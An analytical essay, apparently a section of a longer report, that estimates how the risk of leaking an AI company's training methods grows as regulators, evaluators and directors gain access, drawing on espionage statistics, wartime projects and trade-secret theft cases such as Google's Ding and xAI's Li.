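Overseers and staff rarely all talk freely with one another. If four officials, three evaluators and nine directors joined the 20 staff who know the training method, and each group talked only among its own members, the number of pairs who talk to each other would rise from 190 to 235, or 24%, while the number of people would rise by 80%. If all 36 talked freely, there would be 630 pairs. The true figure is somewhere in between, since overseers need to question the staff but mostly do so in meetings rather than socially.

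### The risk each organisation adds

Quist counts people, messages and copies, but not organisations. Since an intruder can get into a party's systems however few of its people are authorised, each party also brings a fixed risk of its own. Add a yearly leak rate μ (mu) for each organisation's systems to the rate λ for each person, and the chance of a leak within t years from m organisations with n people between them is

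P = 1 − exp(−t × (μm + λn))

Suppose each organisation's systems leak at a rate of 0.02 a year and each person leaks at a rate of 0.001. Twenty people in one organisation have a combined rate of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, which gives a yearly risk of 3.9%. If the same 20 people are spread over five organisations, the combined rate is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the risk is 11.3%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies and their overseers, and the result depends heavily on them. If each organisation's rate were 0.001, the two risks would be 2.1% and 2.5%.

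At the higher rate, an organisation adds as much risk as 20 people. An evaluator who sends three researchers adds 0.023 to the total rate. Sending six would bring that to 0.026, while adding a second evaluator with three more researchers would bring it to 0.046. Under this assumption, a company reduces risk only a little by keeping each team small, and much more by limiting the number of places that keep a copy. A party whose people read the document in the company's office and take nothing away adds little risk beyond that from the people themselves.

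This conflicts with Quist's advice to divide people up. Twenty people in one organisation make 190 pairs, but only 30 if they are split into five isolated groups of four. The split cuts careless talk by 84% but makes the risk from computer systems five times as large. A company should therefore prefer few parties if it worries mostly about hackers, but can accept more if it worries mostly about loose talk.

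Some evidence on the number of parties comes from finance. In *More insiders, more insider trading*, Acharya and Johnson (2010) studied private-equity buyouts of American public companies from 2000 to 2006. The investors and lenders financing a buyout know about the bid before it is public, and trading on that knowledge is illegal in the stock, options and bond markets. Acharya and Johnson counted the institutions in each deal and looked for suspicious trading just before the announcement. Suspicious trading in shares and options was more likely when more institutions put up equity, and suspicious trading in bonds and credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) was more likely when more institutions lent money.

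Suspicious trading in each market rose with the size of its own group of insiders, so the number of parties probably does matter. If larger deals simply attracted more rumours, suspicious trading in every market should have risen with both counts. Acharya and Johnson stress that they do not accuse any institution they counted. Their earlier *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* also found more signs of insider trading in credit default swaps when more banks had lending or monitoring relations with the company. Neither result separates an organisation's fixed risk from the risk of its people, since more institutions also means more people. Insider trading is also a poor stand-in for hacking, because an insider has to choose to trade.

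### Weak parties, shared suppliers and secrets already out

Adding up rates makes sense when leaks happen roughly at random, but an intruder chooses where to attack. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of getting the training method from the company, 2% from the regulator, 5% from the board and 10% from the evaluator. If the intruder makes one attempt and picks a party at random, the chance of success is 4.5%. If the intruder knows which party is weakest, the chance is 10%. For an intruder who knows this, adding a fifth party with a 3% chance doesn't change the risk, while adding one with a 30% chance triples it.

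Against this kind of attacker, the number of parties matters mainly because a longer list is more likely to include a very weak one. But a patient state can try all four, which gives it a 17% chance of succeeding, so the risks add up again. Targeting also greatly affects Quist's onward-passing factor, which rises from 1 in 100,000 for a random listener to about 1 in 100 when an adversary has chosen the project.

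A shared cause of leaks can flatten the curve. In the example of 20 people in five organisations, suppose that half of each organisation's rate of 0.02 comes from a cloud supplier they all use. A failure at the supplier is a single event for all five, so its 0.01 counts only once, and the organisations' total rate is 5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 instead of 0.10. The yearly risk of a leak falls from 11.3% to 7.7%. A new party that uses the same supplier adds less risk than one with its own supplier.

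This safety is misleading, because a breach of the supplier exposes everything that all five parties store there. Sharing a supplier matters most when the company has divided a secret. Suppose the training method consists of two halves that are useless separately, and two parties hold one half each. Each party has a 2% chance per year of leaking its half. If the leaks are independent, the chance that both halves leak in the same year is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If half of each party's risk comes from a supplier they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high. A company that relies on dividing a secret therefore has to check who stores the pieces as well as who reads them.

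A new recipient also adds less risk when the secret may already be out. Suppose 1,000 insiders, each with a leak rate of 0.001 per year, have known a method for two years. There is an 86% chance that at least one has already leaked it. If 50 overseers with the same leak rate join for the third year, they add only 0.24 percentage points to the chance that the method has leaked by the end of that year. They would add 1.8 points if the company knew that the method was still secret at the start of the third year.

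Quist calls losing a secret in this way de facto declassification, and suggests recording how many people have known a secret and for how many years. This record can't show that a leak has happened, so a company that uses it to justify wider sharing is guessing that the secret is already out. If the true leak rate is closer to one in a million, the method is almost certainly still secret after two years, and the overseers add a real but tiny risk.

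### Deterrence and the number of suspects

Whether someone leaks on purpose depends partly on whether they expect to be caught. A leaker in a group of five is one of five suspects, but investigators may never open a case if the group has 500 people. Quist cites a 1988 panel discussion on how the Justice Department handled such cases. The department often began by asking how many people had access to the information, and if the answer was several hundred, it probably didn't investigate, because there were too many people to check thoroughly.

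Later accounts fit this. According to MuckRock's *The 11 questions the Justice Department wants answered in leak cases*, the Attorney General required answers to a standard list of questions before deciding whether to ask the FBI to investigate, and two of the questions concern who had access. Agencies often did not supply this information. The department received 278 reports of classified leaks from 2009 to 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 2010 it had told Congress that most such reports did not contain enough information to open an investigation, most often because they did not identify everyone with authorised access. The FBI found suspects in about half of the cases it investigated from 2005 to 2009, but prosecution was "extremely rare".

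The government may investigate a leak even when many people knew the secret. Valerie Plame was a CIA officer whose covert role became public in 2003. The CIA wrote in *Unauthorized Disclosure Investigation* (2021), its answers to the standard questions, that her covert relationship with the agency was "widely known throughout the Intelligence Community". The government investigated anyway, under a special counsel.

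If people feel safer leaking when there are more suspects, each person's leak rate rises with the size of the group, and the total grows faster than headcount. Suppose that 20 insiders each have a leak rate of 0.0005 a year, and that adding 50 overseers doubles everyone's rate to 0.001. The expected number of leaks rises from 0.01 to 0.07 a year, seven times as many for 3.5 times the people. A sixth of the increase comes from the original insiders. Adding the overseers caused that part too, but the company would be wrong to blame it on their conduct. The doubling is invented, and the real effect could be much smaller.

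Acharya and Johnson show that the same number of insiders can produce very different amounts of insider trading, depending on enforcement. If regulators investigate a deal whenever trading before the announcement exceeds a fixed volume, and always catch the culprits, ten insiders or 20 will share the same safe volume, so total insider trading will not rise with their number. If each insider's chance of being caught does not depend on how many others there are, the total rises with the number of insiders. If expected punishment falls as the group grows, trading together becomes safer, and an insider may gain by tipping off friends.

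In their model, investigations cost more when there are more insiders, so a regulator with a fixed budget has a reason to spend less on the largest deals. They argue that enforcement should instead become stricter as the number of insiders rises. Their buyout data suggest that American enforcement had not done this.

A fixed ceiling like theirs would be hard to copy for AI secrets. Unusual trading shows up in market data, but a training method sold by an insider leaves no such trace. The company that owns the method may have to rely on records of who opened the file and when, which are of little use for detecting a leak made in conversation. When several parties hold the method, each can plausibly blame the others, and the company has no power to search a regulator's offices.

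Even good attribution has limits as a deterrent. Attorney General Janet Reno told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (2000) that leaks to the media had frustrated administrations of both parties for decades. According to FAS, she did not think criminal prosecution was the most effective answer, partly because leakers are hard to identify and trials tend to produce further leaks. She preferred stricter rules on contact with the press, regular reminders, and penalties such as revoking clearances. A company can apply similar rules to its own staff, but it depends on regulators and auditors to penalize theirs.

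## Leak rates in classified programs

The leak rates in the examples so far were invented or came from three scandals. American records on classified information allow a better estimate. Millions of people hold a security clearance, official permission to see classified material, and the government began counting them systematically in 2010. A Pentagon research centre keeps a list of Americans who spied, and the Justice Department counts the leaks that agencies report to it as possible crimes. Dividing the number of spies or leaks in a year by the number of cleared people gives a rate per person per year.

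### Spying

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) analyses a list of 209 Americans who spied or tried to, compiled by the research centre PERSEREC. Sixty-two of them held no clearance when they began, and the status of nine more is unknown, so a rate for cleared people should count only the remaining 138.

The number of cleared people is harder to establish for the early decades. It was 4,917,751 in October 2012, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* notes that it may have been higher at times during the Cold War. The table assumes four million throughout. If the true figure was between three and five million, each rate would change by at most a third.

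| Began spying | Known spies | Held a clearance at the start | New spies per million cleared people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 0.36 |

Over the whole period the rate is about 0.5 spies per million people per year. At that rate, the 36 people who might know the training method would produce one spy every 56,000 years. Quist's 1 in 100,000 fits these figures if it covers a decade, which makes it about one in a million per year. The earlier comparison with overheard talk used it as a yearly figure and therefore overstated the rate of spying tenfold.

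The leak rate in the 1980s was more than three times the rate before or after. Herbig describes an influx of young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. They also had an obvious buyer, since the Soviet Union and its allies were the intended recipients in 66% of attempts that decade, compared with 13% after 1990. The leak rate per person therefore depends partly on whether there is a buyer.

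The list of 209 includes 54 people whom the authorities caught before they had passed on anything. It also includes people who would not have appeared on a list of current recipients. Ten of those without a clearance relied on their memory of classified information after their access had ended, among them Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst who received a life sentence. Another 21 had an accomplice with access, such as Gwendolyn Myers, who worked in a bookshop and a bank and transcribed for Cuba the notes that her husband brought home from the State Department.

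### Press leaks and carelessness

An agency that suspects a criminal leak of classified information can send the Justice Department a report called a referral. The department has released yearly totals of these referrals in response to Freedom of Information Act requests.

| Year | Referrals | People eligible for access | Referrals per million eligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46 | 4.9 million | 9 |
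| 2013 | 55 | 5.1 million | 11 |
| 2016 | 37 | 4.0 million | 9 |
| 2018 | 88 | 4.1 million | 22 |
| 2019 | 71 | 4.2 million | 17 |

The Federation of American Scientists reports 183 leak referrals for 2005 to 2009. Adding the later yearly figures brings the total to 788 by the end of 2020, or about 49 a year. With 4.5 million cleared people, that is about 11 referrals per million people per year, some 20 times the rate of spying.

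The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, but only 2,949,756 who had it. Counting only people with access raises the 2019 rate from 17 to 24 per million.

The newest yearly total is 55 referrals for all of 2020, according to a Justice Department letter. The Intercept (2021) reports the same number for only the first three quarters. If the number of cleared people had not changed since 2019, 55 referrals would be about 13 per million cleared people.

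The number of referrals depends on how often agencies report leaks as well as how often people leak. Referrals fell to 18 in 2015 and reached 120 in 2017, when a new administration was demanding action against leakers. Enforcement has since intensified again. In April 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced two referrals and said a third was on its way, according to Axios' *Gabbard says she's referred intel leaks to the DOJ* (2025). WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon and the Justice Department had set up a joint task force to prosecute leakers. A rise in referrals after these efforts wouldn't prove that people were leaking more.

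The totals also miss many leaks. The Federation of American Scientists says agencies do not refer disclosures that are accidental, insignificant or officially authorised. The press-leak rate therefore counts only leaks that an agency considered serious enough to report, and the true rate must be higher. Few referrals lead to a culprit. Between September 2001 and February 2008 the FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media, and none reached prosecution.

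Carelessness is more common than spying. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects companies that do classified work, recorded more than 800 security violations in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system, ExecutiveGov reported. About a million contractor staff held clearances in 2019, so that is roughly 800 violations per million people per year. Many of these spills may not have exposed anything to unauthorised people, and inspectors probably miss others. But even if only one in 20 became a leak, accidents would be about 80 times as common as spying.

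### The atomic bomb and Bletchley Park

Most cleared people know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for, so the average leak rate across all of them is a poor guide to the risk that one valuable secret leaks. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is a closer comparison. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make.

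At least five Manhattan Project workers were working for Soviet intelligence. Four were at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. The fifth, George Koval, monitored radiation for the army at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later in Dayton, Ohio.

Compartmentalisation limited some of the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project much more than others. Greenglass could offer only rough sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses, and he did not understand the physics. Fuchs had worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb, and before that on uranium enrichment in New York, so he could describe both. Los Alamos was less divided than the other sites because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists heard about one another's problems. Koval's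 job as a safety inspector took him into parts of Oak Ridge that most workers never saw. Compartmentalisation does little to limit inspectors, who have to go everywhere, and an AI company's overseers could be in the same position.

Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, but each gave the Soviets a description of the implosion design, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core. Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The second leak was useful even though it went to the same government, because it made the first more believable.

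Careless talk was far more common than spying. Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached someone not authorised to have it. If the project amounted to about 300,000 person-years, that is about 5,000 cases per million people per year, compared with 17 spies per million. Careless talk was therefore about 300 times as frequent, though much of it probably gave away little.

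The work of Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers, leaked to the Soviet Union about three decades before the general public learned of it. Around 9,000 people worked there at its peak. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Moscow during the war. He confessed to British investigators in 1964, but newspapers did not expose him until 1979. The general public learned of Bletchley's work in 1974 from *The Ultra Secret*, a book by the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham, although a French officer had published an account of how Enigma was broken a year earlier.

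Press leaks appear to be about 20 times as common as spying in peacetime America, but at Bletchley a spy passed on secrets three decades before they reached the press. Few Bletchley veterans seem to have wanted the public to know, while spying needed only one person who wanted a particular government to know. If an AI company's training methods have not appeared in the press, that is almost no evidence that a foreign state lacks them.

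Bletchley's long silence was remarkable, but not extremely unlikely. Nine thousand people kept quiet for 29 years, a total of about 260,000 person-years. At the American referral rate of 11 per million person-years, a group that size would have about a 1 in 18 chance of avoiding any press leak over that period. Bletchley's staff were probably more discreet than that rate implies, but Bletchley is a selected example, famous because its secret lasted.

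The next table orders these groups by size. The person-years for the wartime groups are rough estimates based on their peak size and growth rate.

| Group | Person-years | Known spies | Spies per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–1945 | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Bletchley Park, 1939–1945 | 20,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Whole Manhattan Project | 300,000 | 5 | 17 |
| Cleared Americans, 1980s | 40 million | 50 | 1.25 |
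| Cleared Americans, 1990–2015 | 104 million | 37 | 0.36 |

The leak rate per person falls as the group grows. Foreign intelligence services concentrate on the places with the best secrets, which tend to be small, and larger groups include more people with nothing worth stealing. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that adding people makes each of them more trustworthy. Los Alamos was part of the Manhattan Project, and its leak rate was about 60 times that of the project as a whole.

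For an AI company's most valuable methods, the Los Alamos rate of one in a thousand per person per year is the more cautious choice. It is the same as the rate invented for the earlier examples. At that rate, there is a 3.5% chance that at least one of the 36 people who know the training method becomes a spy in any given year. Wartime Los Alamos was unusual, though, because the Soviet Union was an American ally and several of the spies were sympathetic to communism. A company with less determined adversaries could reasonably use a much lower rate.

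### When very many people have access

The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies had failed to share information that might have helped stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. It urged them to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". After the attacks, agencies put more material on networks that many people could search.

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used SIPRNet, a network that carries information up to the Secret level. Estimates of how many people could use it ranged from about half a million to around three million. The State Department had made its diplomatic cables available there, and Manning copied more than 250,000 of them. In late 2010 the department cut the link between its cable database and SIPRNet, and the Pentagon restricted copying to discs and memory sticks. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to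 detect insider threats.

Edward Snowden had access as a systems administrator, one of about 1,000 at the NSA, according to its director, Keith Alexander. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Alexander said the agency would cut that number by about 90%, and it began requiring two people for some sensitive tasks. Snowden worked for a contractor, and Herbig found that contractors made up 21% of spies after 1990, compared with 11% or 12% before. She links the increase to the hiring of contractors after 2001.

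The government cut the number of people with security clearances by more than 635,000 in fiscal 2014, but the number with access to classified information fell by only 164,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). Removing clearances from people without access does little to reduce the risk of leaks.

Jack Teixeira, a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to a Discord chat group in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress friends. He had a Top Secret clearance because he maintained computer systems. ODNI counted 1,251,958 people with actual Top Secret access in 2019, which is an upper limit on how many could have seen similar material. A court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years. The Pentagon shortened the distribution lists for some intelligence. The Air Force disciplined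 15 people after its inspector general found that supervisors had noticed Teixeira looking at material he did not need and had failed to report it fully.

Three such cases in about 14 years, among roughly three million people with access, is one for every 14 million person-years. Large leaks were rare despite wide access, but that access made each one very large. FAS notes that the number of leak episodes is unrelated to the amount of material disclosed. Agencies sent 33 referrals in 2010, the year of Manning's releases, fewer than in any other year from 2009 to 2014.

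The expected number of leaked documents is the number of people with access, times each person's leak rate, times the number of documents each leaker can take. If an organisation doubles its recipients and also doubles what each can open, the expected number of leaked documents quadruples. Harm can therefore also grow with the square of the group's size even if colleagues don't talk to each other, which Quist's version requires. If an evaluator who needs one report gets a login to the company's whole research archive, a leak is no more likely, or only slightly more likely, than if they had received just the report, but the loss from a leak would be far larger.

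### Spies nobody has caught

All the spying rates are too low because some spies are still undetected. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuba in 1983, but the American public did not learn of it until 2013. The number of publicly known spies at Los Alamos doubled between 1990 and 2019. In 1990 the public knew about Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall's name came out in the mid-1990s, after the government released decoded Soviet messages, and Seborer's came out in 2019, more than 70 years after the war.

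This delay affects recent figures most. If spies had started at a steady pace between 1990 and 2015, and the FBI had caught them after ten years on average, it would have caught about 64% of them by the end of 2015. The 37 known cleared spies would then imply a true total of about 57, not counting anyone who is never caught.

Herbig found that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last, and calls this heartening. Some of the fall may be real, but a person who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and the most careful recent spies are the least likely to be on the list. Many of those the FBI does catch were bad at spying, such as the 28% of the latest group whom the authorities stopped before they passed on any information.

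The people in these counts have also passed background checks. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* estimates that if 80% of applicants get a clearance, a member of the general public is about 20% more likely to be a spy than a cleared person. That estimate could be far too low, because if the rejected 20% of applicants included 90% of the would-be spies, the general rate would be eight times the cleared rate. An AI company's directors may not have had comparable checks, and nobody knows how much difference that makes.

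Even the number of people with clearances is uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) puts the "national security population" at about 5.4 million in October 2022, but this includes people eligible for sensitive jobs as well as for classified information, so it isn't comparable with the 4.2 million of 2019. GAO also checked 305 clearance statistics from 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete.

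### Can the data show faster-than-linear growth?

The number of cleared people fell by about a fifth between 2013 and 2016, from 5.1 million to just over 4 million (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), which looks like a natural test of how leaks grow with headcount. Leak referrals should have fallen from 55 in 2013 to about 44 if leaks rise in proportion to headcount, or to about 35 if they rise with its square. The actual number in 2016 was 37 (Federation of American Scientists, *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016*).

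The neighbouring years undercut this apparent support for the square law. Referrals rose from 18 in 2015 to 120 in 2017, and neither law predicts anything like that. The test also fits the theory poorly, because Quist's square law concerns people who share a secret and talk about it, and four million cleared people do not all share one secret.

The two wartime projects are no better for this purpose, because they differed in what they were hiding, who wanted it and how the work was divided, as well as in size. A proper test would compare groups of different sizes that hold equally valuable secrets. No published study has done this, and it would need to be large. If 10 in every million people leak to the press each year, a programme of 1,000 people would average one leak a century. Researchers would have to follow a hundred such programmes for ten years to see about ten leaks, and the smaller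 programmes needed for comparison would leak even less often.

Government files might already contain some of the necessary information. If agencies always answered the Justice Department's questions about who had access to a leaked item, researchers could check whether leaks come disproportionately from widely shared secrets. They would also need the access lists for a sample of secrets that did not leak.

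## Trade-secret theft by employees and business partners

Companies hold secrets without security clearances, and no government department counts their leaks. The main evidence on who takes their secrets comes from lawsuits.

### Who gets sued

*A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) was the first statistical study of trade-secret cases in American federal courts. In more than 85% of the cases, the owner accused an employee or a business partner, according to *Just the Stats, Please*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A second study by Almeling's team covered 358 state-court cases from 1995 to 2009, according to Aber Law Firm's *Survey of 358 Trade Secret Cases*. In that study, employees or business partners were accused in 93% of cases, according to the law firm Littler.

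Of the groups in these figures, business partners are the most like overseers, because they too are outsiders the owner chose to let in. But partners usually want to use the secret commercially. Tim Durst, a Texas trade-secrets lawyer, told The Texas Lawbook that suits arise when employees change jobs and when business ventures fall apart. An evaluator has no business venture with the company, though its researchers do change jobs.

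Court cases probably exaggerate the share of thefts by insiders, because an owner can only sue someone it can name. Suppose insiders and unknown hackers each commit 100 thefts, and owners sue over 20 of the insiders' thefts but only two of the hackers'. Insiders would then be the defendants in 91% of cases, although they committed half the thefts. Someone looking only at court figures couldn't tell this situation from one in which insiders commit nine thefts in ten. The figures also leave out unnoticed thefts and disputes settled before anyone sued.

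The number of federal trade-secret suits is rising. The analytics firm Lex Machina counted about 1,100 new federal cases a year from 2010 to 2016 and about 1,400 a year from 2017, according to Law360's *Littler, Ogletree Pace Firms As Trade Secret Suits Hold Steady*. In 2025 there were more than 1,500, a record, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*. The increase doesn't measure growth in theft, because some of it came from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let owners sue under federal law. Calculating a leak rate per person would also require knowing how many people hold trade secrets.

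### Ding and Google

Linwei Ding wrote software for Google's supercomputers, and his job authorized him to see confidential material about their chips, their software and the AI models that ran on them. Prosecutors wrote in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) that Google limited access to the stolen material to employees whose work related to it. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

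A shorter access list might not have prevented this theft, because Ding would probably have been on it. The length of the list mattered more at the trial, where the defence argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep its secrets, as American law requires for trade-secret protection. The jury disagreed, but a company that shares a secret carelessly gives a future thief the same argument. Almeling's team found that courts are more likely to accept that a company took reasonable measures if it used confidentiality agreements, so companies have a legal reason to make their overseers sign them.

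Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. In early December 2023, Google noticed him uploading files to a second account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. Google's investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

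Google had been logging file transfers all along but had no reason to look at Ding's. Some of its badge records were misleading because another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China.

In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of former Google engineer Ding's January espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand. In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department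 sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. A theft conviction doesn't require any of those acts, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Google's designs reached anyone else.

### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

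Xuechen Li joined xAI in early 2023 as part of a 20-member technical team that trained the company's language model, Grok, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sues former engineer over leaking Grok secrets* (2025). Many more people may have had access to the code by the time he left. xAI accuses him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

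The dates come from xAI's complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Li copied the files on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of security logs. According to xAI, Li admitted at a meeting on 14 August that he had taken documents. A court issued a restraining order against him in September, and the FBI began a criminal investigation.

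In its separate suit against OpenAI, xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. It alleged that Li had opened the copied code from OpenAI's network, that another engineer had copied infrastructure code, and that a finance executive had taken a plan for expanding its data centres, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, Konduparty (2026) reported. In June 2026 the judge dismissed the suit for the second time, now with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. She ruled on whether xAI had adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI, so her decision did not settle whether Li took the code.

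### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Chen Li-ming left Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. The judge said Chen was believed to have used his relationships with former colleagues to get secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). He photographed and copied what they gave him access to.

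The number of TSMC engineers who could open the files does not appear to be public, but Chen would not have been among them because he had already left.

Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026) reports that Chen obtained the information between 2023 and 2025. Parameter's *Ex-TSMC Engineer Gets 10-Year Sentence in Landmark Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that TSMC's internal monitoring detected suspicious access patterns in July 2025, so the theft had gone on for at least a year and a half by then. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other engineers to between two and six years. Another Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence for deleting image files that Chen had copied.

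The court also ordered the Tokyo Electron unit to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3.2 million) and fined it another NT$50 million for failing to supervise its staff, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. TSMC said during the investigation that the unit was not a competitor and that nobody had passed the secrets to a third party. Such penalties give organisations a reason to supervise their staff. An AI company could try to create the same incentive by putting financial penalties in an auditor's contract, but it could hardly do this with a regulator.

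### How long a theft goes unnoticed

The longer a company takes to notice a theft, the less confident it can be that it still has a secret. Suppose somebody steals from a company once every five years on average. If the company takes 19 months to notice, as Google did, there is a 27% chance at any given moment that at least one theft has gone unnoticed. If it takes 17 days, the chance is 0.9%. With faster detection, the company can better judge whether it still has a secret worth withholding from overseers, although it can't retrieve the copies.

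These delays are probably shorter than is typical. Logs helped expose all three thefts, but an engineer who repeats a method from memory leaves no record in them. Thefts that companies never notice also don't lead to lawsuits.

### People who have left

A staff list shows who can open a file today, but former employees still know what they learned, like the evaluator's former researchers in the earlier example. If 15 of the 100 employees who know a training method leave each year and their replacements learn it, 75 former employees will know it after five years. They may also have kept copies and, as Chen's case shows, may still have friends at the company.

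The risk of a leak also rises when employees leave. Li copied the files three days before he resigned, and Ding was negotiating with a Chinese startup while he copied his. An estimate can reflect this by counting departures as well as person-years. In an example with invented rates, 100 employees each have a leak rate of 0.0005 a year while employed, and each of 15 departures a year has a 1% chance of causing a leak. The expected number of leaks is then 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 a year. Cutting departures to five a year would halve that, even though the same number of people would know the method at any one time. If departures do matter this much, a company should care how often an evaluator replaces its researchers as well as how many it sends.

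Most of what employees take with them when they leave a company is legal to use. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) cites a study by Bhide, who found that the vast majority of founders of America's fastest-growing private companies in 1989 had adapted ideas from their previous jobs. It also discusses a Google case that came before Ding's. Waymo, Google's former self-driving-car division, alleged in 2017 that engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken more than 14,000 documents weeks before leaving to found a company that Uber later bought.

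Companies can make leaving more expensive by delaying part of employees' pay, for example with shares paid out only after some years. xAI instead let Li sell millions of dollars' worth of shares, partly to keep him, and he copied the files on the day of the second sale.

### What protection does to loyalty

A company that reacts to such cases by restricting access to more of its files may change how its staff feel about keeping its secrets. David Hannah studied this question in *Should I Keep a Secret?* (2005), distinguishing access restrictions, which limit who may enter an area or open a document, from handling procedures, which govern what people may do with sensitive information once they have it. Google had both, but Ding's job got him past the access restrictions, so only the handling procedures were left to stop him.

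In the formula for leak risk, access restrictions reduce the number of people, n, while handling procedures are meant to reduce each person's leak rate, λ. But access restrictions could also raise λ. If employees take a locked folder as a sign of their employer's distrust, they may feel less obliged to protect what they do know. Cutting a list from 100 people to 60 reduces the risk by 40% if nothing else changes, but by only 10% if the remaining 60 become 50% more likely to leak. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for actual leaks.

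According to interviews in *Knowledge protection in firms*, HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard, mostly kept communication open and left many security decisions to its staff. It relied on training and mentoring to teach them how to behave, partly because it couldn't monitor much of what they said to each other. Researchers also understood that mishandling secrets would damage their careers, at HP and at similar organisations. The lab did restrict some material, and on one software project it tagged sensitive source code to trace who had received it.

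The interviewers were surprised that staff guarded clients' information more closely than technical information. Staff did so because they didn't expect other leading technology firms to spy on them or buy stolen secrets, an assumption AI companies have less reason to make. The interviewers were also surprised that staff complained more often about the delay security rules caused than about lost creativity. Delay matters for a technique that may be valuable for only a few months, because a company could lose more of its lead by slowing its own researchers than by accepting a small risk of a leak.

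This evidence comes from interviews with people at one company and doesn't include a count of leaks. The setting also differs from oversight because an employer can train its staff over years and promote the discreet ones, whereas an evaluator's researchers may arrive for a few weeks with habits they learned elsewhere. For this reason, the study's framework predicts tighter restrictions between organisations than within them.

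### Company size and exposed credentials

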